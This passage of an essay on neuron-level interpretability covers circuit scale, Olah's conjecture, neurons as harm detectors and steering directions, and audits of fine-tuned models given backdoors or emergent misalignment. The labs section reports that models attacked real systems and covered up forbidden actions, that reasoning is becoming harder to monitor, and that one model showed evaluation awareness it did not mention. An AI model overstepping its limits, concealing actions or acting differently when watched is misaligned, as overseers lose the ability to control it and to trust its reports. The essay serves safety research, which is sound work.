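The number of neuron descriptions grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the number of possible interactions between neurons grows with the square of that number. Any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer, so Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons that could interact.

Most of those pairs hardly matter for any one task. The subject-verb circuit that Arora and colleagues found has about 200 neurons, and so at most about 20,000 pairs. Researchers can therefore study a narrow behavior in detail even in a fairly large model, if they know which behavior to study. But a description of the neurons leaves out the attention layers, and Dravid and colleagues caution that Rosetta neurons are only part of what models share.

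Parts of a model can also have effects together that their separate effects don't predict. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a model toward a different task but, when added together, steered it toward an unrelated third task. Another vector steered toward four different tasks depending on its strength. The experiment shows that a researcher who knows what two vectors do separately still has to test them together. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, it doesn't show how often neurons combine unpredictably.

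### Olah's conjecture

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes a conjecture by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, about how interpretability changes as models become more capable. Olah conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, while slightly more capable ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. Under this conjecture, interpretability then rises until about human-level performance, as the concepts become crisper, and falls again as models develop concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien to people. In a comment, Olah called the post a pretty accurate description.

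The conjecture is about capability, which depends on architecture and training as well as size. Its main example was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. Size can't explain this, because InceptionV1 has only about a ninth as many parameters.

Later evidence for the rise is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues found no newer image model that people understood better than InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues found that about a third of neurons were interpretable in the standard language models they trained, at every size. Dravid and colleagues found a rise for Rosetta neurons and a fall for the others.

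Cammarata's smaller versions of InceptionV1 were coarser but still legible, which casts doubt on the explanation that a lack of capacity caused the first fall in interpretability. If this result holds more widely, something else made early networks confusing, and a better architecture might have fixed them without making them larger.

There is less evidence about the final fall in interpretability. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human player, Olah guessed that it used concepts human players lack, but hoped that people could still learn them with more and more effort. Cammarata reported similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, which is evidence against a steep fall so far, but those audits are preliminary.

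Hubinger thought the final fall in interpretability might come from relying on a human interpreter, and that AI assistance could keep it level or even raise it. This idea has held up fairly well. AI agents now describe neurons much more accurately than GPT-4 did in 2023, even though they are describing a far more capable model. But people still have to understand those descriptions, and one sentence can't explain a concept that takes an expert months to learn.

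Daniel Filan made a different objection in a later review of the post. A system can use concepts that are easy to understand and still have internals that are hard to interpret, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover ordinary human concepts from the wiring of a brain. A frontier model could likewise have crisp concepts but few neurons that match them, as we would expect from superposition.

### Neurons as detectors and steering directions

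A more practical test is whether neurons can be used in place of the trained tools that researchers now rely on. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to detect harmful text and steer behavior. They chose the neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and the tokens it appears to promote according to the J-lens. Neither method required labeled examples.

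| Job | Compared with | How neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword or similarity search | Generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labeled examples | Usually worse |
| Steering behavior | Trained methods | About as well |

Superposition could explain why trained classifiers usually outperform neurons. If a network spreads a concept over many neurons, a classifier that reads all of them can use more of the information about it. But a classifier could also do better if every neuron were fully interpretable, because "harmful text" is a human-made category that may include fraud, weapons and threats, each with its own neurons. The classifiers' advantage therefore doesn't favor either view of the mixed majority of neurons. A trained classifier is the better choice for a developer with plenty of labeled examples, while neurons are more useful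 for new kinds of harm that nobody has collected examples of.

The steering result is encouraging for a different reason. Steering with a neuron's output vector bypasses whatever normally activates the neuron, so even a neuron with confusing inputs can provide a good steering direction. A neuron may therefore be useful for control without being selective in the sense that most of the size comparisons measured.

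Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to find out how fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, changes it. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so researchers don't need to search for each neuron's counterpart. Shone and Dunlap studied models that had deliberately been given hidden problems. Some had backdoors, behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly elsewhere, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

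Comparing the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, and Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that work from the weights. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If this is also true of frontier models, a developer could describe a base model's millions of neurons once and use the descriptions for every version trained from it.

Some of the remaining difficulty may come from the tools. The J-lens averages over many text positions, and some of them add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that mostly discards the noisy positions and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They present this as an early result, but it suggests that some neurons' outputs may be clearer than they look.

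### Whether the inputs set the difficulty

All of these results depend on the text that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work on neurons but argues that this dependence matters more than Goodfire acknowledges, since people want interpretability mainly because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. An explanation that works on familiar text may fail in those situations, where people need it.

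The essay lists five kinds of text that would make a harder test:

- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens and phrases that set off strange behavior
- system prompts and other documents that developers give special emphasis in later training
- jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and other malicious requests

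Ordinary sampling can easily miss such inputs. If a kind of passage occurs once in a million passages, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy from a comparison with random text, so we can infer little from it about accuracy on these inputs. Shone and Dunlap also cite an earlier finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

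Defenders of neuron-level work can point to the AI agents used by Tigges and colleagues, which could write new text that activated neurons very strongly. The neurons' descriptions therefore predict activations beyond the text that researchers collected. But because the agents wrote text to fit the descriptions, this only tests whether a neuron responds to what its description covers. It could miss a jailbreak that activates the same neuron for an unrelated reason.

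A stronger answer is that a neuron's output vector is the same for every input. Unfamiliar text can change when the neuron is active and how strongly, but not which direction it writes in. Researchers who know what that direction does can therefore partly predict the neuron's effect on inputs they have never seen. Hewitt's results limit this answer, since a direction's effect can depend on its strength and on what else is present.

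Defenders can also point out that architecture matters, since changing it made more neurons look interpretable in InceptionV1 and in most of the language models that Elhage and colleagues trained. The range of inputs therefore can't be the only thing that determines how hard a network is to interpret, though neither experiment used inputs as unusual as those on the list.

The essay's simplest and perhaps most useful test is whether we learn more from an explanation than from reading the prompt. Knowing that a JavaScript neuron is active adds nothing if we can see the JavaScript. A neuron that tracks whether the user is lying would be much more valuable. Researchers usually recognize a neuron's concept by looking at the text that activates it, so the easiest neurons to label may often be the least informative. Larger models could therefore have more legible neurons without their behavior being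 much easier to predict.

### What the labs are working on

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of model cognition at other levels of detail.

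Much of Lindsey's case is about urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know why they did so. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

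None of this is evidence that neurons have become harder to interpret, but how much the selective ones help depends on the goal. A larger number of selective neurons could make it easier to investigate a single incident, which requires explaining only the parts of the model that were involved. A complete explanation of the model would also have to account for the growing number of neurons that are not selective.

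Anthropic also has tools that don't depend on individual neurons being selective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to turn an activation from the residual stream into a text description, and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to preserve information about the activation. It can do this whether the information was in one neuron or spread over thousands.

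Researchers used a method trained to describe a model's activations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, although it didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so they checked these findings with independent methods. Tools like this make selective neurons less essential for auditing, though the neurons could provide one such check.

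Little is publicly known about individual neurons in closed frontier models, whose developers don't release the weights. Published studies of neurons in large models mostly use open-weight families such as Pythia, Llama and Qwen. In a partial exception, Elhage and colleagues examined small samples of neurons from Anthropic's own models in 2022. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet described directions in the residual stream, not neurons. testingthewaters expects at least some of the open-model results to carry over to closed models. Reported results from open models with trillions of parameters make it less likely that size alone would prevent this, but closed models may still differ in their architecture and later training.

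A developer could test this without releasing any weights by matching the neurons of a closed model with those of an open one and publishing only the counts and selectivity scores. The largest comparison by Dravid and colleagues took about a day on eight GPUs. Two models with ten times as many neurons each would have 100 times as many pairs to compare, which would take about a day on 800 GPUs.
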